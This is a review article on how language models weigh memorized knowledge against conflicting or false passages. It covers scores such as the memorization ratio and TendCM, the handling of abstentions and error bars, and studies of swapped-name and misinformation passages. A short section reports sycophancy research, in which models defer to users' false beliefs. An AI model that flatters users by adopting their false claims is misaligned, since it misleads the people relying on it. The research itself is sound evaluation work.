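# Measuring Whether Language Models Prefer Correct Evidence to Misinformation

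## Conflicting evidence, prior knowledge and what counts as a good answer

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text, which enables it to answer questions in ordinary language. It can draw on what it learned in training or on text supplied with the question, and the two sometimes disagree. Since about 2021, researchers have built tests around that disagreement. They give a model a correct passage and a false one, or only a false one, and record whether its answer matches the correct information or the false claim. The results matter for search assistants and other products that read documents for users, because the web contains errors, jokes and deliberate falsehoods, and because a model's training goes out of date.

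### Two places an answer can come from

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the adjusted weights encode many facts. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge, and other researchers call it memory. A plainer name is prior knowledge, meaning whatever a model can answer from training alone. Researchers check for it with a closed-book test, in which they ask a question without a passage. The reply is the model's memory answer, which may be right or wrong. Context is text placed in the prompt for the model to use, such as a pasted document or a search result.

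A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Hungary is", a typical model gives "Budapest" a high probability. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) put a false statement about a country's capital before the question and compare the probability of the memorized city with that of the city in the prompt.

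Search tools routinely combine what a model learned in training with text from outside it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for passages that look relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), calls conflict inevitable in such systems because the documents keep changing while the model's weights stay fixed.

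A language model can give a wrong answer by relying on outdated training data or by repeating false web pages. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the event and received an answer denying that it had happened. That version's training data ended in September 2024. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question and got the right answer, which came from a web search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search, since nobody is likely to have retrained the model in two days. As an earlier example of the second failure, Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, recall the search engine that in May 2024 advised people to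 put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. It had accurately reproduced advice from the web, where the sources were a forum joke and a satirical article.

### Three kinds of conflict

Suppose a user asks which country holds the men's football World Cup. Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, so the right answer is Spain. Argentina had held the title since 2022, so a model whose training data ended before the 2026 final will have Argentina as its memory answer.

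Xu and colleagues sort conflicts by where the rival answers come from. In a context-memory conflict, a passage contradicts the memory answer, as when a model that learned "Argentina" is given a report of the 2026 final. In an inter-context conflict, the passages contradict each other. For example, a search might return that report and a 2023 profile of the Argentine team. An intra-memory conflict is within the model's weights. A model trained on text from before and after the final might answer "Spain" to one wording of the question and "Argentina" to another. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces such inconsistency mainly to conflicting information in the training data.

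Single-passage tests create a context-memory conflict by giving the model one passage that contradicts its memory answer. Paired-passage tests create an inter-context conflict by giving it two passages that support rival answers. They seldom create this conflict in isolation, because the model usually has a memory answer too, and one of the passages may agree with it. Intra-memory conflict is mostly a measurement problem. If the memory answer changes with the wording of the question, a single closed-book question is not enough to establish it.

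The 2023 team profile was written honestly, but it supports a false answer to a question asked now. These tests count it as a misinformation passage because the label depends on the answer a passage supports, not on its author's motives. Many disagreements between passages involve no falsehood. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types of conflict: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Augenstein similarly separates static facts from those that change over time and those that depend on viewpoint. Asking which passage is correct makes sense only if the question has one right answer when it is asked. Even then, contradiction is common, and *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25% of open-domain questions bring back contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous.

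### Why no fixed rule works

With one question and one passage there are four cases, since the memory answer can be right or wrong and so can the passage.

| Memory answer | Answer in the passage | Result of always trusting the passage | Result of always trusting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (right) | Spain (right) | Right | Right |
| Spain (right) | France (wrong) | Wrong | Right |
| Argentina (wrong) | Spain (right) | Right | Wrong |
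| Argentina (wrong) | France (wrong) | Wrong | Wrong |

When both sources are wrong, a model can avoid error only by abstaining, for example by replying "unsure". The sources may not even disagree, which would have been a warning. An old model given the 2023 profile has "Argentina" in both its training data and the profile, but this agreement is weak evidence because both are out of date for the same reason.

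Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, score models on these cases by averaging their accuracy when the passage is correct (Acc_t) and their accuracy when it is false (Acc_f). Acc_t can reach 100%, but they argue that Acc_f cannot exceed the model's closed-book accuracy, meaning its accuracy with no passage, because a false passage will not teach the model an answer it lacks. Two models that both score 60% on false passages may therefore have been misled to different degrees. If the first also scores 60% with no passage, the false passages have not lowered its accuracy. If the second scores 90% with no passage, they have lowered its accuracy by a third. Acc_f can slightly exceed closed-book accuracy in multiple-choice tests, where a model that merely distrusts the passage can eliminate one option and guess among the rest.

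How much each fixed rule costs depends on how often the passages are right. Pham Van and Tran give a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Let π be the share of questions that come with a correct passage, and m the model's closed-book accuracy. If the model always answers, the average scores are:

- always trust the passage: π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1
- always trust memory: m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

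When m is 0.6, trusting memory scores 0.2 regardless of how many passages are correct. Trusting the passage scores 0.8 when nine in ten passages are correct and −0.2 when four in ten are. The two rules score the same when π equals m. Pham Van and Tran prove more generally that the score of any rule that ignores π is linear in π. Someone who knew π could switch rules as it changed and always get the highest score that any of these rules gives.

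The GRACE benchmark holds each question fixed and changes only the accompanying facts, which come from the public database Wikidata. On a scale from −100 to 100, methods that let the model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) follow the context or choose for itself scored between 64 and 72 with correct facts. When the facts pointed to a wrong answer, the same methods scored between −57 and −74. Two methods that start from the model's memory avoided that drop, but scored only 40 and 1 with correct facts. The model's memory was also unreliable. Without any context, the model answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly.

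The same scoring determines when a model should abstain. An answer with probability q of being right scores q − (1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above one half. The threshold depends on the penalty: if a wrong answer lost three points, as it might in medicine, q would have to be above three quarters.

### Three standards of a good answer

So far, we have assumed that a good answer is a true one. Many tests of conflicting evidence use a different standard, and readers who overlook this can easily misread the results.

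Huang and colleagues use truth as the standard, so the model should give the correct answer whether or not the passage is correct. This standard is most convincing for ordinary factual questions. Someone who asks how to make pizza sauce wants good advice, and a faithful summary of a joke doesn't help them.

Faithfulness means keeping to the supplied text. The case for it is strongest in legal work. A lawyer who asks what date a contract carries wants the date in the file, and a model that "corrects" the file from memory is dangerous. *Thomson* (2026), on continual training of frontier models, connects FaithEval, a 2024 faithfulness benchmark, to legal practice. If case materials are incomplete, the model should abstain, and if they contradict each other, it should report the contradiction.

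FaithEval also includes passages that contradict common sense or world knowledge. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a model passes these items if it follows the false premise. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that models often fall back on common sense instead, which lowers their score here but would raise it under the truth standard. The word "accurate" can also mislead. In a test set that *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) uses, a random name replaces the right answer in each passage, and a model counts as "accurate" if it repeats that name. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) goes further and expects the model to abstain whenever the passage lacks the key information, so a correct reply from memory counts against it.

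The remaining standard is whether the model changed its answer as much as the evidence warranted, given the information it had. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend this standard in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a study of models that defer to users' false beliefs. They judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proved correct, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true. The case for this standard is strongest with breaking news, when the model cannot check a report against the eventual facts.

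This standard also penalizes reluctance to change any answer, which tests with only false claims would reward. Shapira and colleagues recorded how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user or a more credible source. In half of the questions, the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But much of this resistance was reluctance to change any answer, since Opus 5 adopted even the credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. The evidence standard also requires someone to decide how much weight a given source deserves, which is difficult for real web pages because they come with no figure for their reliability. Experimenters can stipulate one, for instance by telling the model how often the source has been right before. Bayes' rule then determines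 how much the model should change its confidence, provided its starting confidence is also known.

Each of the three standards can require a different answer to the World Cup question. If a model's training ended in 2025, its answer from memory is Argentina. Suppose the user asks who holds the title now, and the prompt contains one unsigned forum post saying that France won the 2026 final. The true answer is Spain, and the answer faithful to the prompt is France. On the evidence, the model should say that it is unsure, because there is good reason to think its answer from memory may be out of date and only weak reason to believe the post. A model that guessed "Spain" would be correct, but it would get no credit for how it handled the evidence.

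Which standard applies depends on the task, as Xu and colleagues point out, and an instruction can specify it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sentences that contradicted their training. When told to answer only from the document, the models did so almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The instructions therefore worked only partly, and Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found the same of GPT-5.2 in *Task Matters*. When the task called for only the model's own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

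Reporting the disagreement is also a respectable reply when two passages conflict, but a test that accepts only one answer marks it wrong. *Who's Who* (2024) recommends that models tell users about a conflict instead of silently choosing a side, and Sun and colleagues likewise expect both answers when they supply two conflicting passages.

### What "prefer" means

A model prefers correct evidence if, over a given set of questions in a given format, its answers match the correct passage more often than the false one. Scores such as the memorization ratio (M_R) and the evidence tendency (TendCM) summarize counts of this kind. The word "prefers" implies nothing about whether the model wants, trusts or believes anything in the human sense.

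It also does not identify a cause. A model whose answer agrees with the correct passage may have compared the two texts, or it may have picked whichever one matched its memory answer, and the replies would look identical. To separate such explanations, researchers have to change the set-up and see how the answers change. Shapira and colleagues tested whether models repeat a user's mistake in order to please, though they concede that they "cannot directly establish what a model 'thinks'". They told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount in both conditions, which counts against the idea that the models were trying to please the user.

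A preference in this sense also need not be a stable trait of a model. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the model and the false statement fixed and changed only the phrasing of the question. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that opens with "Of course" changed the share of memory answers by as much as 95 percentage points.

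## Turning answer counts into a preference score

Two formulas turn the replies in a conflict test into a single number. Both compare the number of answers on each side and leave out replies that take neither side, such as "unsure", so two models can get the same score while behaving very differently.

### Two formulas for one measure

The memorization ratio (M_R) came first. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wanted to know how often a model repeats what it learned in training when the passage in front of it gives a different answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage, then replaced the answer in that passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States entered the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023),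 in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, later applied the ratio to chat models and wrote it as:

M_R = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

Here f_m is the number of memory answers and f_c is the number of answers taken from the conflicting passage. A score of 1 means the model always kept its memory answer, 0 means it always switched to the passage, and 0.5 means it did each equally often.

The evidence tendency (TendCM) comes from the MisBench benchmark, which Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, built to test models on false passages:

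TendCM = (R_c − R_m) / (R_c + R_m)

R_c is the share of correct answers, and R_m is the share of misinformation answers. The subscript m stands for memory in the first formula and misinformation in the second. A score of 1 means that every counted answer was correct, −1 means that every one repeated the misinformation, and 0 means that the two were equally common. A model that scores 0 may have been undecided, or it may have answered every question confidently and been misled on half of them. Only graded scores based on probabilities can distinguish these cases.

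Peng and colleagues compute both scores only on questions that the model answers correctly with no passage. The memory answer is then the correct answer, so M_R = R_c / (R_c + R_m). The remaining share, 1 − M_R, is R_m / (R_c + R_m). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

TendCM = M_R − (1 − M_R) = 2M_R − 1

On such questions, the two scores measure the same thing on different scales. An M_R of 0.6 corresponds to a TendCM of 0.2, and an M_R of 0.9 to a TendCM of 0.8. Reporting both adds no information, and a gap between two models looks twice as large in TendCM. Peng and colleagues plot M_R for their single-passage test and TendCM for their paired-passage test, so readers have to convert one score to compare the plots.

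Whether a high M_R is good depends on the standard used to judge the model's answers. Longpre and colleagues treat a high M_R as a failure because they want the model to follow the passage. For Peng and colleagues, a high M_R is a success because their passages are false and they judge answers by whether they are true.

### When the memory answer is wrong

The identity fails when the memory answer is wrong. For example, the model whose memory answer to the World Cup question is Argentina might receive both the report of Spain's 2026 win and the 2023 profile of the Argentine team. If it answers "Argentina", M_R goes up because the model kept its memory answer, and TendCM goes down because the answer is false. On such questions TendCM = 1 − 2M_R, so a model that always keeps its wrong memory answer scores 1 on M_R and −1 on TendCM.

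Some test sets mix the two kinds of question. Xie and colleagues deliberately kept wrong memory answers, since a model's weights encode those too. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works, the 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 44.6% correctly and 44.4% incorrectly with no passage. For example, it named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage that conflicted with its memory gave the correct name, Otto Preminger. Keeping Ransohoff after reading that passage raises M_R just as much as keeping Paris as the capital of France after reading a fabricated one.

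Suppose that a model receives one correct and one false passage for every question, that one of the two always agrees with its memory answer, and that the memory answer is right on a fraction p of the questions.

| What the model does | M_R | TendCM | M_R when p = 0.5 | TendCM when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps its memory answer | 1 | 2p − 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always gives the correct answer | p | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
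| Picks a passage at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

When half the memory answers are wrong, a model that always picks the correct answer gets the same M_R as one that picks at random. TendCM gives these two models different scores, but it gives the random model the same score as one that ignores the evidence and always keeps its memory answer. Scoring questions with right and wrong memory answers separately solves this problem, as the ClashEval benchmark does with its two bias rates.

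A low M_R can also reflect ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the original answer will score near 0 however it weighs the evidence. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio cannot distinguish between behaviours on questions where the model may never have known the original answer.

### What dropping the abstentions does

Xie and colleagues let the model choose "Uncertain". Peng and colleagues offer "Unsure", "Not in the option" and an irrelevant answer. Neither formula includes these replies. To see the effect, suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions and that both could answer all of them correctly beforehand.

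| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30 | 75 |
| Misinformation answers | 10 | 25 |
| "Unsure" | 60 | 0 |
| M_R | 30/40 = 0.75 | 75/100 = 0.75 |
| TendCM | 20/40 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Correct minus misinformation, over all questions | 20/100 = 0.20 | 50/100 = 0.50 |

The two models tie on both preference scores, even though model B gives two and a half times as many answers of each kind, correct and false, as model A. The last row is TendCM multiplied by the share of questions to which the model gave either a correct or a false answer, which is 0.4 for A and 1 for B.

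If A's 60 "unsure" replies were instead wrong answers that neither passage supports, M_R and TendCM would stay the same, although the model would be wrong on 70 of the 100 questions. Such answers can be common. In a 2021 study, Longpre and colleagues altered the passages, and their models then gave a third answer, usually a wrong one, to a large share of the questions they had answered correctly before.

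In one of Xie and colleagues' results, the ratio M_R rose even though the model gave its memory answer less often. They gave Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, one passage supporting its memory answer, one contradicting it, and some irrelevant passages. With one irrelevant passage, the model gave its memory answer 63.5% of the time and the rival answer 33.6% of the time. With three, the figures were 58.9% and 27.8%. M_R works out to 0.65 with one irrelevant passage and 0.68 with three. Irrelevant answers, which M_R excludes, rose from 2.6% to 13.1%.

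If a model abstains on every question, both formulas divide zero by zero and the score is undefined. Reporting 0 in that case is misleading, because an M_R of 0 means that the model always followed the passage and a TendCM of 0 means an even split. Models do sometimes abstain on most questions. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT only irrelevant passages, it chose "Uncertain" for 72% to 83.5% of the questions.

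The number of abstentions also depends on how hedges are classified and on who or what judges the answers. *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, included ten questions with no supported answer. One system refused all ten cleanly. Another refused none cleanly and mostly hedged, so whether it looks careful or reckless depends on whether hedges count as abstentions or answers. The study's model judge agreed with human coders about refusals in only 45 of 80 cases, while a set of fixed rules agreed with them in 67.

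*REIN* (2026) sets rules for such cases in advance. Its parser classifies every reply as either a substantive answer, an explicit "I don't know" or an invalid output. It reads only the final answer, so doubts expressed during the reasoning don't count. A reply that gives several conflicting answers is invalid. That rule is too strict for a test with two passages, where the best reply may be "the sources disagree, one says Spain and the other Argentina", so such a test needs a separate class for replies of this kind.

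The denominator of M_R can also change with the wording of the answer options, even when the model stays the same. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an "Unknown" option to true/false logic questions. Three models, including GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The models chose a meaningless extra option, "Cerulean", almost as often. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had little effect.

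### How precise the scores are

Abstentions also reduce the number of answers behind a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a proportion s measured on n independent questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). For M_R, n must be the number of answers in the ratio, which is 40 for model A and 100 for model B. Using 100 for model A would make its standard error more than a third too small. TendCM's standard error is twice that of M_R because its scale is twice as wide.

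For the difference over all questions, each reply scores +1, −1 or 0. If c is the share of correct answers and w the share of wrong ones, the variance of a single score is (c + w) − (c − w)². That gives 0.36 for A and 0.75 for B, and dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives the standard errors. Following Miller's suggested layout, they stand in parentheses:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
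| M_R | 0.75 (0.068) | 0.75 (0.043) |
| TendCM | 0.50 (0.137) | 0.50 (0.087) |
| Correct minus misinformation, over all questions | 0.20 (0.060) | 0.50 (0.087) |

In the last row, B leads by 0.30. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that lead would be √(0.060² + 0.087²), or about 0.105, and a 95% interval would run from 0.09 to 0.51. So 100 questions are enough to separate two models that M_R cannot separate. Since both models answered the same questions, Miller would compare them question by question, which usually narrows the interval. If their scores had a 0.5 correlation, the standard error would fall to about 0.077. This method helps M_R less, because it can pair only the questions on which both models took a side.

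These calculations assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that 95% intervals based on this assumption contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions. The Wilson interval for M_R is 0.60 to 0.86 for model A and 0.66 to 0.82 for model B. The choice of interval matters most when M_R is near 0 or 1. A model with five correct answers, no misinformation answers and 95 abstentions has an M_R of 1 and, by the simple formula, a standard error of zero, but its Wilson interval runs from 0.57 to 1.

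Treating replies to the same question as independent also makes the standard error too small. MisBench has 18 false texts for each question, and a model that knows the answer well is likely to resist many of them, so 18 replies to one question provide less information than replies to 18 separate questions. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Pham Van and Tran account for it by resampling whole questions, with all their versions, when they compute confidence intervals.

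### Scores that include every question

Plain accuracy divides correct answers by all questions, which gives A 0.30 and B 0.75. It measures how often a user gets the right answer, but it scores "unsure" the same as a falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this kind of scoring encourages guessing. An abstention always scores zero, while any guess has some chance of being right, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining.

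A net score subtracts the wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the share of correct answers minus k times the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Setting k = 0 gives plain accuracy, and k = 1 gives the bottom row of the table for A and B. "Wrong" has to include third answers as well as misinformation, or the model with 60 irrelevant errors would keep its score of 0.20 instead of dropping to −0.40.

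The choice of k can change the ranking. Model A scores 0.30 − 0.10k and model B scores 0.75 − 0.25k. B is ahead when k is below 3. At k = 3 both score zero, because each model is right on 75% of the questions it answers, which is the break-even point for that penalty. At k = 4, the penalty that *Why RAGs Hallucinate* uses for company knowledge bases, A scores −0.10 and B scores −0.25, both lower than the zero a model would get for answering no questions.

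Accuracy and net score can diverge widely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models closed-book on 6,000 factual questions and scored them with k = 1 on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. In April 2026, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 was first in accuracy with 57% and third in net score with 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. One model can also lead on both measures, as Claude Fable 5.2 does on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, which implies wrong answers to about 12% of the questions.

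Training can also move the two measures in opposite directions. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model equally for a correct answer and for admitting uncertainty. The paper reports that after this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Over all questions, that comes to about 18% correct and 27% wrong. Overall accuracy therefore fell slightly, while the net score rose from roughly −0.5 to −0.09.

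A net score can favor models that abstain. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have put it fourth among their 36 models. The same effect appears in conflict tests. Pham Van and Tran used Llama-3.1-8B to run several methods on a version of ClashEval in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts. GenRead, a method that works from the model's memory and ignores the document, scored −9.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, while their own system scored −29.1. GenRead scored higher because it abstained on 62% of the questions. On the unaltered documents, it scored 53.9 points lower than their system.

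### What to report

Each of these numbers answers a different question.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| M_R | When the model chooses between its memory and the passage, how often does it choose memory? |
| TendCM | Among answers that are either correct or misinformation, how far do the correct ones outnumber the rest? |
| Accuracy | How often does a user get the right answer? |
| Net score | Do the right answers outweigh the wrong ones, at a stated cost per error? |
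| All outcome rates | What did the model do with every question? |

The outcome rates are the most useful, because a reader can compute everything else from them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) comes close to providing them by reporting M_R beside the share of all questions that still get the original answer. Dividing that share by M_R gives the proportion of questions on which the model gave one of the two competing answers, which a reader could not compute from M_R alone. For model A this is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40.

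A minimum report would contain:

- the number of questions, and how many the researchers excluded and why
- the number of correct answers, misinformation answers, other wrong answers, abstentions, replies that report both sides and unusable replies, with separate counts for right and wrong memory answers
- the rule for classifying hedges
- either M_R or TendCM, with the number of answers behind it and an interval
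- a net score over all questions, with the value of k

Exclusions belong on the list because they can change the result of a comparison. In *MARO*, one system led another by 0.141 on the 90 answerable questions, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Adding the ten unanswerable questions cut the lead to 0.060, and the interval then included zero.

Even with full counts, we can't tell whether the abstentions were sensible. Evaluators can include questions with no correct option, as *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does, and credit abstention only on those. They can also repeat the questions that models abstained on, this time without the "unsure" option. Ling and colleagues did this with their true/false questions, and the models got about 66% of the repeated questions right. At k = 1, answering them would have scored an average of 0.32 points per question, compared with zero for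 abstaining.

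## Experiments with one false passage

How often models abandon a memorized answer after reading one false passage varies widely across tests. In 2021, one model trained on news questions gave its memorized answer up to 75% of the time. In 2026, GPT-5.5 adopted a one-sentence falsehood 98% of the time. Much of this variation comes from differences in training and test wording.

### Swapped names

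The 2021 result comes from the study in which Longpre and colleagues swapped the names in passages. They mainly used T5, an early Google language model, which they trained further to answer questions from a passage. When the training questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, M_R depended on how familiar the test question was.

| Test questions | M_R |
|---|---|
| The training questions themselves | 29.5% |
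| New questions whose answers also occur in the training set | 27.1% |
| New questions whose answers do not occur there | 1.5% |
| Questions about news articles | 9.3% |

The 1.5% may reflect ignorance rather than openness to new information, because Longpre and colleagues did not select questions by testing whether the model could answer them without a passage. On unfamiliar questions, the model could have copied whichever answer the passage gave, first the right one and then the false one. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes a current design that avoids this problem by asking each model every question five times without a passage before adding a contradictory one.

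Larger T5 models kept more of their memory answers. On familiar questions, M_R rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Models trained with less relevant search results also relied more on memory. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced reliance on memory, from the 27.1% in the table to 1.9%. By the truth standard this does harm, because the retrained model almost never keeps a right answer that the passage contradicts, though Longpre and colleagues present it as a remedy.

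*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* extended the test to as many as 100 passages per question, with the same false answer in every passage that had contained the right one. M_R fell to 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The study also varied the number of passages per question in training, which mattered more than the number in the test.

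| Passages per question in training | Passages shown in the test | M_R, Natural Questions | M_R, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

A model trained on 100 passages per question rarely used its memory, even when it saw only one passage. This is probably because 100 search results for a Natural Questions question contained the right answer 89% of the time, against 49% for a single result, so training rewarded copying from them. The models' results are not strictly comparable, because the researchers tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly.

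A low M_R does not show that the model understood the passage, either. In another test, the researchers left the answer in place but negated the verb, so a sentence saying the 1995 Buffalo Bills won their American football division now said they "did not win" it. Even when every sentence containing the answer had a negated verb, the model given 100 passages still produced the original answer 71% of the time. Its answers seem to have depended mainly on finding a phrase of the right type, and little on what the sentence claimed.

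Whether a model accepts a false passage also depends on how researchers write it. Swapping a name can leave clues that the passage is false, as when a passage calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to keep their answers from memory when shown passages edited this way, but gave them up when shown fluent passages written from scratch.

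### When the memory is wrong

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, separated questions that a model could already answer from those it got wrong. They asked eight models each question with no passage and then supplied three passages that contradicted the reply. If the reply was right, the passages were false, and if it was wrong, they were correct. A high M_R is therefore good in the first case and bad in the second. These are the Natural Questions results for four of the models:

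| Model | M_R, memory right and passages false | M_R, memory wrong and passages correct |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 9.83% | 2.83% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 13.10% | 12.92% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 8.47% | 17.53% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 18.14% | 50.69% |

ChatGPT kept about half of its wrong answers after reading correct passages, but less than a fifth of its right answers after reading false ones. Jin and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in an area overestimate their ability. In their view, capable models lack confidence in what they know and persist in their mistakes.

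This reading depends heavily on one model, ChatGPT, whose gap was 33 percentage points on Natural Questions and 20 on TriviaQA. None of the other seven models had a gap above 10 points in that direction, and most had one in the opposite direction.

Scoring may explain part of ChatGPT's result. With no passage, its replies matched the reference answer exactly on only 26% of the questions, yet on average they contained 60% of the reference answer's words, probably because ChatGPT tends to write full sentences. If the researchers sorted replies by exact match, they would have put many right answers in the wrong-memory group, where keeping a right answer after reading a correct passage would look like stubbornness. In that group, ChatGPT's replies contained 63% of the words in the passages' answer and LLaMA2 13B's contained 60%, but ChatGPT's M_R was almost three times as high, which also fits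 this explanation.

The two groups differ in their passages and questions, as well as in whether the memory answer is correct. ChatGPT wrote the false passages, which Jin and colleagues wanted to be coherent and confusing, while the correct ones appear to be ordinary Wikipedia text. A passage written to support one answer probably states it more plainly than an encyclopedia article does. The questions that a model gets wrong are also likely to be harder or more ambiguous.

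Jin and colleagues also measured confidence and found that the wrong answers models kept had notably high probabilities. This only weakly supports their interpretation, because models are more likely to keep a high-probability answer when evidence contradicts it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

A fairer comparison would use false passages in both groups. Jeripity Venkata ran this test in 2026, expecting wrong answers to be the most resistant to change, but found the reverse in Llama 4 Maverick. It adopted the false answer on 83.0% of the questions it had previously got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no significant difference. Models tend to be right about facts that appeared often in their training data, and such facts are probably harder to displace. The prompts and models differ from those used in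 2024, so this is not a replication, but it casts doubt on the Dunning-Kruger reading as a general account of capable models.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on requests and suitable responses, and it helps turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested whether instruction tuning makes models easier to mislead. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph supporting a wrong option. One question is which state was the first in the United States. The correct answer is Delaware, but the paragraph supports Virginia on the grounds that the Jamestown colony dates from 1607.

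Their misinformation susceptibility rate takes the questions that a model answered correctly beforehand and gives the share on which it then picks the option the paragraph supports. It equals 1 − M_R if the model never picks a third option. The researchers put the paragraph either in a message from the user or in an earlier message from the assistant, meaning the model itself. On the questions drawn from Natural Questions, the rates before and after tuning were:

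| Model | User message, before | User message, after | Assistant message, before | Assistant message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

In three of the four models, tuning made false text more misleading in the user's message than in the assistant's. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts susceptibility from the assistant's messages to the user's. But on these questions, only Llama-3-8B became less susceptible to false text in the assistant's message after tuning, while the other three models became more susceptible to it.

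The rise may be due more to the models following instructions than to their accepting the passage as true. The prompt's instructions were to answer "based on the document" and to pick one option, and tuning is meant to make models follow instructions. Under the faithfulness standard, picking Virginia is the right response to that prompt.

A further experiment supports this interpretation for GPT-4o. The researchers changed the instruction to tell the model to use its own knowledge if the document seemed to contain incorrect information. GPT-4o's average rate on the same questions fell by 69%, from about 44% to roughly 14%. (The paper's main text gives the drop as 69.1 percentage points, but the formula in its appendix shows that the figure is a relative change.) GPT-4o mini's rate fell by 20%, and the rates for the four tuned open models in the table barely changed. All these models date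 from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

### The same passage in different tasks

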